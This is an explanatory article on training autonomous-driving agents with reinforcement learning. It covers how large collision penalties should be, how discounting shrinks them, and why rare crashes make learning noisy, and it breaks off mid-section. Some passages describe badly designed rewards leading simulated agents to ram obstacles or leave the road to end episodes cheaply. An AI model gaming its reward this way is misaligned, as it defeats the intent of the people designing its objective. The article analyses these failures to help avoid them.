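# Using Reinforcement Learning to Teach Driving Systems to Avoid Rare Collisions

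## How rewards and penalties train a driver, and how rare collisions are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that actions with high scores become more likely. Researchers have used it to build superhuman players of chess and Go, and they have applied it to driving, mostly in simulators. In driving, the score goes up when the car reaches its destination and down when it hits something.

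Collisions are hard to learn from because a competent driver almost never has one. A reinforcement learning system learns from its own mistakes, so it gets very few examples of the mistakes that matter most, and developers cannot let it cause collisions on public roads to collect more.

### The training loop

Suppose a learning program, called an agent, is driving a car stuck behind a slow truck on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The agent first receives an observation, which includes its own speed, the gap to the truck, and the positions and speeds of the oncoming cars. It then picks an action, such as pulling out or staying put. A tenth of a second later, the simulator returns a reward for that step and a new observation, and the agent picks again. This repeats until the car passes the truck, runs out of time or crashes. After a batch of these drives, a training algorithm updates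 the agent, which then drives another batch.

The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, so changing the policy means changing the network's weights. An episode is one drive from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, use overtaking as an example. Every episode without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, with smooth, completed overtakes at the high end and endless waiting behind a truck at the low end. An accident makes the return −r, the collision penalty, where r is a large number.

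Working reward functions can be just as short. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used only three terms: a simulated car gained 1 point for reaching a goal position, lost 0.75 for a collision and lost 0.75 for leaving the road.

Many algorithms also give later rewards less weight. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step it lies in the future. The choice of γ matters a good deal for collisions. At ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a crash five seconds away still carries about 60% of its penalty when the car pulls out. With γ = 0.9, it carries about half of one percent, so the decision that caused the crash is barely penalized.

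Writing θ for the network's weights and r₀, r₁, r₂ for the rewards at successive steps, the aim of training is to

maximise over θ: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The E stands for expectation, the average over all the episodes this policy might produce, including chance differences in who else is on the road. Crashes lower this average by an amount that depends on how often they happen and how large the penalty is, but the formula does not rule them out.

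A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given situation onwards if it keeps following its policy. The version called Q gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action, such as pulling out, and then follows its policy.

A value-based method learns Q, and its policy is to take the action with the highest value. The best-known example is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate Q. Suppose (these numbers are made up) that the network estimates the value of pulling out at 0.6 and of staying at 0.1. The car pulls out, gets a reward of 0 for that step, and is now beside the truck with an oncoming car closing fast. Even the best action from there has an estimated value of −2. The algorithm adds the reward to the discounted value of that action, which gives 0 + 0.99 × (−2) = −1.98, and lowers the network's estimate for pulling out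 from 0.6 towards that figure. The network learned the −2 in the same way, from earlier episodes in which a crash followed a step or two later. Over many updates, the crash penalty lowers the estimated value of the earlier decision that led to it. DQN also stores past steps and retrains on random samples of them, so it can learn from a single crash many times.

A policy-gradient method directly adjusts the policy, which here outputs probabilities, perhaps 0.3 for pulling out and 0.7 for staying. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes and calculates, for each one, the change to the weights that would make its actions more likely. It multiplies each change by the episode's return and averages the results. Episodes with high returns make the actions taken in them more likely. An episode with a return of −r makes all of its actions much less likely, including harmless ones from long before the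 crash, and only averaging over many episodes separates these from the actions that caused it. The rarer the crash, the noisier that average. Most current versions therefore add a critic, a learned value function, and score each action by how much better the outcome was than the critic had predicted. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular version, also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 10 or 20% in one round of updates.

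Both families are "model-free", meaning that the agent learns from experience without building a predictive model of the traffic around it. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covered about 100 studies that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found that more than 80% relied on model-free methods. In most of these studies, then, the agent has to experience the collision penalty before it can learn from it. If pulling into a short gap has never led to a collision, the agent has no evidence against doing it.

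### Why copying human drivers is not enough

An obvious alternative is imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recordings. Such recordings are plentiful, and the method needs no rewards or crashes.

The weakness of imitation is that good drivers brake early and keep their distance, so the recordings show a lot of ordinary driving and almost nothing of the half-second in which a collision is still avoidable. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that most available driving data carry little information about such events, and that imitation may fail in them for lack of examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that human drivers are inconsistent, even with themselves, so a network can't match them exactly, and its small deviations can add up over time. A car that has drifted half a metre from where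 any human would have been is in a situation the data don't cover.

Another problem with plain imitation is that its objective scores only the distance between the network's action and the human's, so a slightly wrong steering angle gets the same score on an empty road as it does next to a cyclist. The recordings show what people did but not how bad the alternatives would have been. A penalty adds that information.

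The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a competition for models that imitate real traffic, and the human recordings behind it contain almost no collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues report that in the two top entries of 2024, simulated road users hit each other in 5–6% of scenarios and left the road in 6–12%. These rates don't estimate how often an imitation-trained car would crash, because each scenario includes many road users and the models were built to generate realistic traffic rather than to drive a passenger. Still, models trained on almost no collisions regularly produced them, which suggests that good examples alone are not enough. Many developers train first by imitation and then with rewards.

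### How rare collisions are

Police reported 6,180,241 crashes in the United States in 2024, over 3.29 trillion miles of driving, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. That is one crash per 533,000 miles, or about 858,000 km. Papers on driving agents often quote a rounder 800,000 km from earlier data, and some also cite a much higher rate of one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

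San Francisco is not 35 times as dangerous as the rest of the country, and the reasons matter when judging a trained policy by a human standard.

Part of the gap comes from how the national figure is calculated. It divides total miles driven by the number of crashes, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle. The National Safety Council, a US non-profit, lists 10.9 million vehicles in those 6.18 million crashes, so the average driver is in a police-reported crash about once every 301,000 miles (484,000 km). This per-vehicle rate is the fairer comparison because a policy controls one car, and the San Francisco figure is already calculated per vehicle. Using it reduces the gap to a factor of about 20.

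*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, uses a federal estimate that about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of non-fatal injury crashes are never reported to the police. The National Safety Council estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, and that they involved 23.3 million vehicles, or one vehicle per 141,000 miles driven. Including unreported crashes changes the gap to a factor of nine.

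The rest comes mostly from how minor a contact can be and still count as a crash. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes the study behind the San Francisco number. Cruise, a former robotaxi company owned by General Motors, worked with two university transport institutes that monitored human ride-hail drivers over 5.6 million miles between 2016 and 2018, excluding some faster roads. They found one crash per 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million, including very minor contacts. Crashes with what Cruise calls a meaningful risk of injury came to one per 85,027 miles, so roughly four in five crashes were minor.

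City streets differ from freeways, but police data give little sign that San Francisco's are extraordinary. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that human drivers, excluding freeway driving, had 2.4 police-reported crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 4.63 in Phoenix. The San Francisco figure is probably too low, because some Californian police agencies pass on only some of their property-damage crashes, or none. For injury crashes, which California requires agencies to report, the two cities' rates are nearly equal, at 1.27 and 1.33. The ride-hail study's rate of 64.9 is 27 times the 2.4 police-reported rate for roughly the same city. The two studies also differ in years, exact area and kind of driver, but those differences seem unlikely to explain more than a small part of the gap.

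Deaths are easier to count, and the sources agree much better. NHTSA gives 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, or one per 84 million miles. The rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), and to an estimated 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The National Safety Council's 2024 rate is higher, at 1.30, because it counts deaths within a year of a crash and includes crashes off public roads, while NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road. One death per 100 million miles is a good enough approximation.

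A car that averages 50 km/h and chooses an action ten times a second makes about 350 million choices between police-reported crashes if it drives as well as an average American. It makes nearly 100 billion between deaths, which would take one car more than 300 years of non-stop driving. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their agents for about 2 billion steps. At human crash rates, that much driving would include about six police-reported crashes and almost certainly no deaths.

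An untrained agent acts at random and crashes constantly, so early in training it has plenty of collisions to learn from. As its policy improves, collisions become increasingly scarce. With so few crashes left to learn from, going from decent driving to being as safe as a person is much harder than going from terrible to decent.

That leaves three problems for anyone who trains a driving policy this way. First, they have to decide how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the rewards for a smooth overtake or an on-time arrival. With the reward that Cornelisse and colleagues used, a car that incurs one collision penalty and still reaches its goal ends with a net reward of 0.25 points. Second, the agent has to learn from events that it rarely encounters and that become rarer as its driving improves. Third, it has to learn without causing real collisions, although trial and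 error would normally involve causing them.

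## Setting the size of the collision penalty

Developers have to set the collision penalty relative to what the car can gain by taking a risk, because the penalty's absolute size doesn't determine which policy is best. If they multiply every reward by ten, including the penalty, the best policy stays the same. A penalty of 100 is severe when a completed trip earns 1, but trivial when every second of driving earns 600.

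### The break-even penalty

One way to do this is to ask how often a car would have to crash before it did better by not driving at all. Suppose that a completed trip is worth 1, staying parked is worth 0, and a trip that ends in a crash is worth −r. If the car crashes on a fraction p of its trips, its average return from driving is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−r) = 1 − p(1 + r)

Driving beats parking as long as this is above zero, which means

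p < 1/(1 + r)

With r = 1, a car that crashes on 49% of its trips still earns more reward on average by driving than by staying parked. With r = 99, driving earns more only if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 100.

The same formula gives the penalty that matches a human standard. If a trip is 10 km and people crash roughly once per 800,000 km, the chance of a crash on one trip is 10/800,000, or one in 80,000, so r has to be about 80,000. Any policy that crashes more often than a person then scores worse than a parked car. A smaller penalty would let some of those policies score better than the parked car.

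The answer depends heavily on what counts as a crash. These are the break-even penalties for 10 km trips at the human rates given earlier:

| What counts as a crash | Human distance per event | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact, San Francisco ride-hail drivers | 24,800 km | 2,480 |
| Any crash, including unreported ones, per vehicle | 227,000 km | 22,700 |
| Police-reported crash, per vehicle | 484,000 km | 48,400 |
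| Round figure common in research papers | 800,000 km | 80,000 |
| Death | 161 million km | 16 million |

Shortening trips to 5 km while keeping the reward at 1 per trip doubles r, because the car earns the same reward for half the exposure to risk.

A driving policy mostly chooses between slightly different ways of driving, rather than between driving and parking, and the same penalty determines how much added crash risk is worth taking in those choices. Suppose that overtaking a truck is worth 0.01 of a trip, or about seven seconds saved on a 12-minute drive if only time matters. Overtaking then raises the average return only if the crash probability it adds, multiplied by 1 + r, is less than 0.01. With r at about 80,000, the limit is 0.000000125, or one in 8 million. A hundred such manoeuvres, each at its limit, would add up to one in 80,000, the limit for the whole trip.

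The penalty therefore sets the trade-off between collision risk and other goals, such as arriving quickly, but it doesn't determine the crash rate. A policy trained with r = 80,000 may become much safer than a person when safety requires little delay, for example when the car can leave a longer gap and arrive two seconds later. A policy trained with a small penalty can also drive well if the safe route happens to be the quick one, so the size of the penalty matters when safety and speed conflict.

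### How published rewards compare

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, ran this kind of check on published research. They collected every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the top robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected venues closer to the car industry, for a total of 19. They then arbitrarily chose ten to examine closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they got the missing details by writing to the researchers.

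Their first test compares two drives. In one, the car drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would prefer the second. One of the ten papers used a task in which collisions appear to be impossible, which left nine rewards to test, and seven of them gave the crash a higher score. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where road-safety standards don't apply.)

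The reward in the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator gave the car 1 point per metre of progress and took away 0.00002 points for a total wreck, which cancelled only a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Knox and colleagues calculated that a car that wrecked halfway through a 1 km drive scored about 501, while a parked car scored 0. Another reward took away 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, but every tenth of a second it also gave the car points equal to its speed in km/h. At 60 km/h, the car made up for the penalty in less than two-tenths of a second.

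The second test finds the break-even point for the two rewards that passed the first. Parking isn't always worth 0, so the general version of the formula uses the returns for success (S), parking (P) and a crash (C):

break-even crash probability = (S − P)/(S − C)

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. The returns were S = 0.8 for crossing safely, P = −1 for staying put and C = −10.1 for crashing, so the break-even collision probability is 1.8/10.9, or about 17%. Because a crossing is only about 20 metres long, a car that crashed every 110 metres would do about as well as one that stayed put. The other reward, for driving through crowds, had a collision penalty in the thousands at typical speeds, but it still broke even at one crash per 1.02 km because trips were only 40 metres long and waiting was heavily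 penalised.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37, the estimated effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that would still get more reward by driving than by staying parked.

These calculations involve guesses about speeds and trip lengths, and they add up rewards without discounting, although nearly all of the papers used discounting in training. A gap of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. The test can't show how the trained policies drove, since a weak penalty does harm only where taking risks increases the return. But it does mean that a high return on these rewards is not evidence of safe driving.

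The papers date from 2017 to 2020, but small penalties are still common. *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner on human driving, then refines it with a reward that equals the car's rate of progress, up to 1, if the car avoids a collision, and −1 if it doesn't. Here r = 1, so the reward alone makes driving better than parking at any crash probability below 50%, though the training also penalizes departures from the imitation-trained policy. Cornelisse and colleagues used a reward with r = 0.75, which raises that threshold to 57% if a collision ends the episode. If the car can carry on to its goal after the collision, driving is better than parking even when a crash is certain.

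### When the effective penalty differs from the written one

Even a well-chosen penalty can shrink before it affects a decision, most often because of discounting. In the earlier example of a crash five seconds (50 steps) away, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the fraction of the penalty that counts from 0.61 to 0.08. A penalty of 80,000 then counts for only about 6,200 when the car decides to pull out, while the reward for going faster arrives almost at once and keeps nearly all of its value. One of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined used a factor of 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, which would reduce the fraction in this example to about 0.005.

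The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a step. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) used 0.975, which discounts each step more heavily than 0.99 does. But its simulated car chose an action only every quarter of a second, so a crash five seconds away still counted for 60% of its full weight. Discounting also changes the break-even calculation for whole trips. At 0.99 and ten steps a second, an arrival 12 minutes away is worth practically nothing at the start, so the penalty has to outweigh what the car can gain in the next few seconds rather than the reward for arriving.

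A different distortion comes from ending the episode at a collision. This is the usual choice, and it changes the cost of crashing:

effective penalty = written penalty + value of the rest of the drive

A collision that ends the drive also removes the rewards and penalties that would have followed. If their total would have been positive, the crash lowers the car's return by more than the written penalty. If the rest of the drive would have brought mostly small penalties for time, distance or discomfort, that total is negative, and crashing lets the car avoid them.

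Suppose a reward subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second, to encourage the car to hurry, and 10 points for a collision. A car stuck behind an obstacle loses 1 point per second, so if it expects to wait more than ten seconds, it loses fewer points by ramming the obstacle. A 2019 reward for a CARLA roundabout had similar time and collision penalties, along with points for speed and a 50-second limit. Knox and colleagues calculated that a car that never moved would get a return of −50. With the original researchers' discounting, it would lose about 29 points, still nearly three times the collision penalty.

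To avoid this, the developers of highway-env, a popular set of simple driving simulations, forbid negative rewards in most of their environments and rescale each step's reward to between 0 and 1. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page explains that an agent may otherwise prefer to end the episode by causing a collision if it finds no good way to continue. Raising every step's reward by the same amount makes survival more valuable because a crash cuts the episode short. If all episodes were equally long, it would not change which behavior is best.

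Lost rewards alone are not a sufficient penalty, however. With a discount factor of 0.99, all future steps together are worth at most 100 times the best single step, or about ten seconds of driving. And if the only reward is 1 for arriving, a crash that ends the episode scores 0, the same as staying parked, so driving is worthwhile at any crash probability below 100%. Cornelisse and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in this implicit penalty, because without explicit negative rewards, the value function's estimates can't become too low early in training.

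The alternative is to let the episode continue after a collision. Li and colleagues tried this and found that cars that left the road early in training often stayed off it until time ran out, filling the agent's stored experience with useless examples. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports the opposite problem with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal without touching pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, a version without an extra penalty for getting close to pillars had a 100% collision rate. The reward penalizes the arm at every step for time and for its distance from the goal, so ending the episode early may well have given the smallest total penalty. The final experiments let the arm pass through the pillars and penalized it for each step inside one.

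*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) uses both rules. Its collision penalty is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the car's speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 20 m/s the penalty is three times what it would be at a standstill. Hitting another vehicle ends the drive only if C is at least 0.5.

Scaling the penalty with speed makes sense because braking then reduces the penalty even when the car can no longer avoid a collision. In the reward for driving through crowds, the penalty grew with the square of speed, as 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), so it was 1,500 at walking pace (1 m/s) and 100,500 at 10 m/s.

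Varying the penalty by type of event is riskier. Many rewards penalize hitting a car more than driving onto the verge. When Li and colleagues tried this, their agent learned to drive off the road for the smaller penalty instead of learning to avoid collisions. The problem was worst where avoiding a collision took a series of well-timed actions.

For example, suppose the penalty is 10 for a collision and 2 for leaving the road, and a half-trained car collides half the time when it stays in its lane. The average penalty is then 5 for staying and 2 for leaving, so the car leaves the road. That ends the episode, and the car never practises the braking that would have made staying the better choice.

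Li and colleagues settled on the same penalty of 10 for collisions, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side and leaving the planned route. They describe these trials only briefly and give no figures, so it isn't clear how common the problem is. Equal penalties also give the car no incentive to steer onto the verge rather than hit a pedestrian when it can't avoid both. A developer could start with equal penalties and introduce graded ones once the car can brake and steer competently, but Li and colleagues don't test this.

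### Pricing a crash in money

The penalties so far have been measured relative to the value of a trip, and someone still has to decide how that value compares with a late arrival, a scraped bumper or a death. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all outcomes in money. The reward would then be the change in expected net profit for everyone the drive affects, and would need no further weights. They knew of no driving research that had tried this.

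Governments already do something similar when they decide which roads to improve. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, page updated March 2026) gives $14.2 million as the current US figure for analyses in 2025 dollars. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million.

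USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) puts a dollar value on time as well as on lives: $21.80 for an hour of a traveller's time and $13.7 million for a life, both in 2024 dollars. It applies these values to a hypothetical railway crossing where seven people have died in ten years and 1,000 cars a day wait for two minutes. Replacing the crossing with a bridge or underpass would be worth $9.59 million a year in lives saved and about $403,000 a year in time saved.

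At these prices, saving one passenger one second is worth 0.6 cents, which justifies an added risk of death of about one in 2.3 billion. The same prices give a rough collision penalty. In 2024 the United States had about one road death for every 158 police-reported crashes, so deaths alone make the average crash cost about $87,000. If we assume a 10 km trip is worth $10 to the passenger, r is about 8,700.

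That is roughly a tenth of the penalty that matches the human crash rate. Including injuries and damage would close some of the gap, but the two methods measure different things. The price shows when a trip is worth its risk, and most trips are worth far more than their risk, even with a driver somewhat worse than average. If the car must also be at least as safe as a human driver, that requirement has to be added separately.

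Any finite penalty implies a price for a life, and an infinite penalty would keep every car parked. With r = 80,000 and a $10 trip, for example, the average crash costs $800,000. No usable penalty can therefore satisfy the ethical objection that seems strongest to many people, that a life shouldn't have a price at all. A harder objection to answer is that the official figure comes from what people will pay to reduce risks to themselves, while a pedestrian bears some of the car's risk without getting any of the time the passenger saves.

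There is also disagreement about whether some lives should be valued more than others. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing children's lives at twice as much as adults' lives, the economist W. Kip Viscusi replied that there was "no sound rationale" for it, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). A driving system that followed such a rule would have to estimate the age of everyone it might hit.

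The practical problems are at least as large. In its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013), whose method is still in use, USDOT told analysts to test their results with values from $5.2 million to $12.9 million, about a 2.5-fold range. For crashes as a whole, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA, 2022) found no nationally recommended costs, and each state chose its own. A simulator records only that two objects touched and at what speed, so the developer needs another model to estimate the injuries.

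Other parts of a drive are even harder to assign a value. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert one into another. Even progress is hard to value, because a car that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest, but no commuter would think them equally good.

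Converting a proposed penalty to money is still a useful check. A developer can multiply the penalty by a plausible price for a trip to see whether it amounts to $800,000 per crash or to less than a cent.

### The car that learns not to move

People usually defend small penalties by arguing that large ones teach the car to stay still, and there is good evidence that this happens. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) trained simulated cars to turn across traffic and to merge when other cars might yield, ignore them or speed up. A car lost 50 points for a collision and gained between 10 and 60 for a successful manoeuvre, depending on how quickly it finished. When the researchers raised the penalty to 1,000 to get safer driving, the cars became overly cautious and often didn't attempt the manoeuvre.

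The penalty of 1,000 wasn't large by the break-even formula. A five-second manoeuvre earned about 28 points, so if waiting earned nothing, the car should have gone whenever its chance of a crash was below 2.8%. A half-trained policy can easily exceed that risk, although a driver would normally stay far below it.

*Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) notes that the car may also drive very slowly or stop altogether if the weight on keeping to the desired speed is too small. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) found that simulated walkers performed best with a collision penalty of about 0.05 and worse with either a higher or a lower one. However, that study measured energy use and how often the walkers arrived, so its best penalty isn't necessarily the safest.

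A policy that crashes often enough earns more reward by staying parked than by driving. If a new policy crashes on one trip in five, parking earns more as soon as r is above 4. With r at 80,000, parking earns more until the policy crashes on fewer than one trip in 80,000. A parked car collects no experience of driving, so the policy never improves enough for driving to earn more. Cornelisse and colleagues describe how a policy starts to favor parking. While collisions are much more common than arrivals, most of the feedback is negative, and the agent becomes less likely to take the actions that preceded it, such as accelerating.

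Knox and colleagues agree that this is a problem but reject keeping the penalty small, because a penalty that suits a policy that is still learning to drive is too weak for one that drives competently. They suggest setting the true penalty to match the level of risk that people would accept on real roads, then training with a smaller penalty at first and raising it in stages as the policy improves. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the agent is optimising the reward the developer wanted. Starting from a policy that can already drive would also help.

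The break-even formula can guide how fast to raise the penalty. Driving remains worthwhile for any r below 9 when the policy crashes on one trip in ten, and for any r below 999 when it crashes on one trip in 1,000. Each tenfold drop in the crash rate therefore allows a roughly tenfold increase in the penalty.

Knox and colleagues proposed this schedule without testing it, and its last steps look the hardest. Before raising r to 80,000, the developer has to know that the policy crashes on fewer than one trip in 80,000. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 240,000 simulated trips in a row without a crash, or 2.4 million km.

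## Why rare collisions teach the learner so little

Improving a policy that rarely crashes takes even more driving than measuring its crash rate, because the algorithm must find which changes to its driving make a crash slightly more or less likely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2016 that a penalty large enough to make crashes matter also makes them very hard to learn from.

### The variance argument

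Suppose a policy crashes in a fraction p of its episodes. A crash gives a return of −r, and any other episode gives a return between −1 and 1. Crashes then lower the average return by p × r. As with the break-even penalty, this loss outweighs the gains from reckless driving only if r is larger than about 1/p, and preferably r should be much larger.

The trouble is what this does to the variance, which measures how widely individual returns scatter around their average. Variance equals the average squared return minus the square of the average return. Crashes alone contribute pr² to the average squared return, and the average return can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p), so

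Var(return) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

When p is small and the penalty r is at least 1/p, the second term is negligible and the variance is about pr², so doubling the penalty quadruples the variance.

In the earlier example of 10 km trips, p is one in 80,000 (0.0000125) and r is 80,000. Crashes subtract an average of 1 point per trip, as much as a completed trip adds. The variance is about 0.0000125 × 80,000², or 80,000.

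The standard error of an average is √(variance / number of trips), so reducing it to 0.1 takes 80,000/0.1², or 8 million, trips. About 100 of those trips end in a crash, and the precision of the average depends on that count. A count of 100 random events typically varies by about 10, or 10%, and 10% of the 1-point cost is 0.1. At ten steps a second and 50 km/h, 8 million trips take about 58 billion steps, 29 times as many as Cornelisse and colleagues used for their whole training run.

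That measures only one policy. To distinguish it by two standard errors from a policy that crashes 10% less often, a developer would need about 60 million trips with each. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were aiming for a much lower p, around one in a billion. If r is a billion, reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 100 billion episodes.

A smaller penalty doesn't solve this. With r = 80, the variance due to crashes falls to 0.08, but the average crash penalty per trip also falls, to 0.001 points, which ordinary differences between trips easily hide. Measuring that average to within 10% still takes at least 100 crashes.

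A policy-gradient method needs the gradient of the average return, which is harder to estimate than the average itself. The method multiplies each return by a sum with one term for each step of the episode, so the noise also grows with the episode's length. In the merging task that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied, an episode lasted about 250 steps.

### Why a baseline is not enough

The usual way to reduce noise in a policy gradient is to subtract a baseline, typically the critic's prediction, from each return. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action the agent chose. If all returns lie between 95 and 105, subtracting 100 removes most of the noise. But here nearly every trip returns about 1 and a crash returns −80,000. The average is about 0, so subtracting it barely changes the returns, and no other single number is close to both.

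A critic could do better if its predicted return fell as a crash developed. The prediction would already be low by the last half-second, so the update wouldn't penalise the car's final, irrelevant actions. However, the critic would have to learn to make those predictions from the same few crashes. This is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider baselines an insufficient remedy, as the variance moves from the returns into the baseline estimates.

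Later work supports part of this. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) split the noise in a policy gradient into three parts: which situations the agent visited, which action it picked, and what happened afterwards. A baseline reduces only the noise from the choice of action. When they trained a simulated humanoid, the noise from later events was much larger than the action noise left by an ordinary baseline, so even a perfect baseline would have helped little. They expect baselines that also take the action into account to help more where one action can be disastrous, such as a step off a cliff. Driving has noise from both the choice of action and later events, since a late merge can be a terrible choice and still end well if the other driver brakes.

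A simulator can remove some of the noise from later events, though, because those events can be known in advance. In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) let the baseline depend on future outside events that weren't available to the policy. In one test, an agent assigned incoming jobs to two servers. A burst of large jobs made any assignment look bad, so they compared each outcome with the expected outcome for that particular sequence of jobs. The variance of the gradient fell by a factor of 50, and the trained policy earned 33% more reward.

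The driving equivalent would be to compare a crash with other drives in which the same pedestrian steps out at the same moment. Mao and colleagues prove that such a baseline doesn't bias the gradient if the outside events are independent of the agent's actions. A gust of wind or a scripted pedestrian meets this condition, but a driver who reacts to the car does not. So the 2016 objection is too pessimistic for some simulated hazards but still applies to much of ordinary traffic.

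### What changes when the learner can choose its situations

In the last step of their 2016 argument, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that an agent needs 1/p episodes, on average, to see one accident, which is 80,000 trips in the example. They conclude that any algorithm that optimises the expected return needs at least 1/p episodes.

This is true of an algorithm that simulates whole trips with hazards as frequent as in reality. A simulator doesn't have to work that way, and two lines of research show how much difference the alternatives can make.

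One option is to simulate the rare event more often than it really happens, then correct for the difference. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, weighted each simulated outcome by the ratio of its true probability to its probability in the simulator. They tested this on small random problems with a rare event that had a probability of 0.001 per step. Their estimates were better than the standard method's, even though the standard method got 2,300 steps for each step of theirs. In a larger test, on a telecommunications network whose links occasionally failed, the algorithm itself raised the daily probability of a failure in the simulator from 0.00896 to 0.155.

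In the driving example, suppose a developer makes hazards so frequent that one simulated trip in 100 ends in a crash, and gives each crash 1/800 of its normal weight. If the simulator keeps different kinds of crash in their true proportions, the agent can get the 100 crashes it needs from 10,000 trips instead of 8 million, because it skips most of the uneventful driving between them.

Frank and colleagues assume that the true rate of the event is known and that the event doesn't depend on the agent's actions. A developer may know how often pedestrians step into the road, but whether the car hits one depends on the car's driving policy. The method therefore suits hazards better than crashes, and a developer has to find the right hazards first.

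The other option is to break a rare event into more common steps. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) compares two ways of estimating the probability of a rare outcome. The Monte Carlo method runs many episodes to the end and counts how often the outcome occurs. Temporal-difference learning estimates how likely each situation is to lead to the next and combines these estimates, much as DQN passes the penalty for a crash back one step at a time.

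For example, suppose a crash happens on one trip in 80,000 and requires three things to go wrong in turn, each with a probability of about one in 43. Estimating the crash rate to within 10% by counting crashes takes 8 million trips. If the simulator can start at each of the three stages, about 12,600 short runs from each are enough, or 38,000 in total, and no run has to include the whole sequence.

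Cheng and Weare proved a general version of this for systems with a limited number of distinct situations. As the system grew and the outcome became rarer, the data Monte Carlo needed grew exponentially, while temporal-difference learning needed an amount at most proportional to the cube of the number of situations.

But this advantage depended on where the runs started. It held when the researchers spread the starting points evenly over all situations. When the starting points followed their natural frequencies, the error grew exponentially, and in the largest system the method usually failed to produce an estimate. Their proof also covers only a version of the method that evaluates a fixed policy, stores the values in a table rather than a neural network, and solves for all of them at once. They expect the more common version, which updates its estimates after each step, to converge very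 slowly when the event is rare. It is therefore unclear how much of the advantage would carry over to DQN.

The 1/p bound therefore applies only to learning from naturally occurring traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took it as a reason to leave safety to fixed rules and use learning only to set goals, such as which car to overtake. There may be other good reasons for that design, but the bound doesn't require it when a controllable simulator is available.

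### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng describe the problem more generally, as a "curse of rarity" that affects any neural network whose important examples are rare. They divide all training data into normal events, A, and critical events, B. Each sample suggests an update to the network's weights, Y, and training follows the average of these updates over n samples. They compare two ways of calculating that average:

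- all samples: (1/n) × the sum of every Y
- critical samples only: (1/n) × the sum of the Y's from B, with every normal sample counted as zero

Their theorem assumes that the updates from normal events cancel out to zero on average. Both calculations then give the right answer on average, and the critical-only version is never noisier. With one more assumption, the theorem also says how much noisier the all-samples version is:

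variance with all samples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with critical samples only

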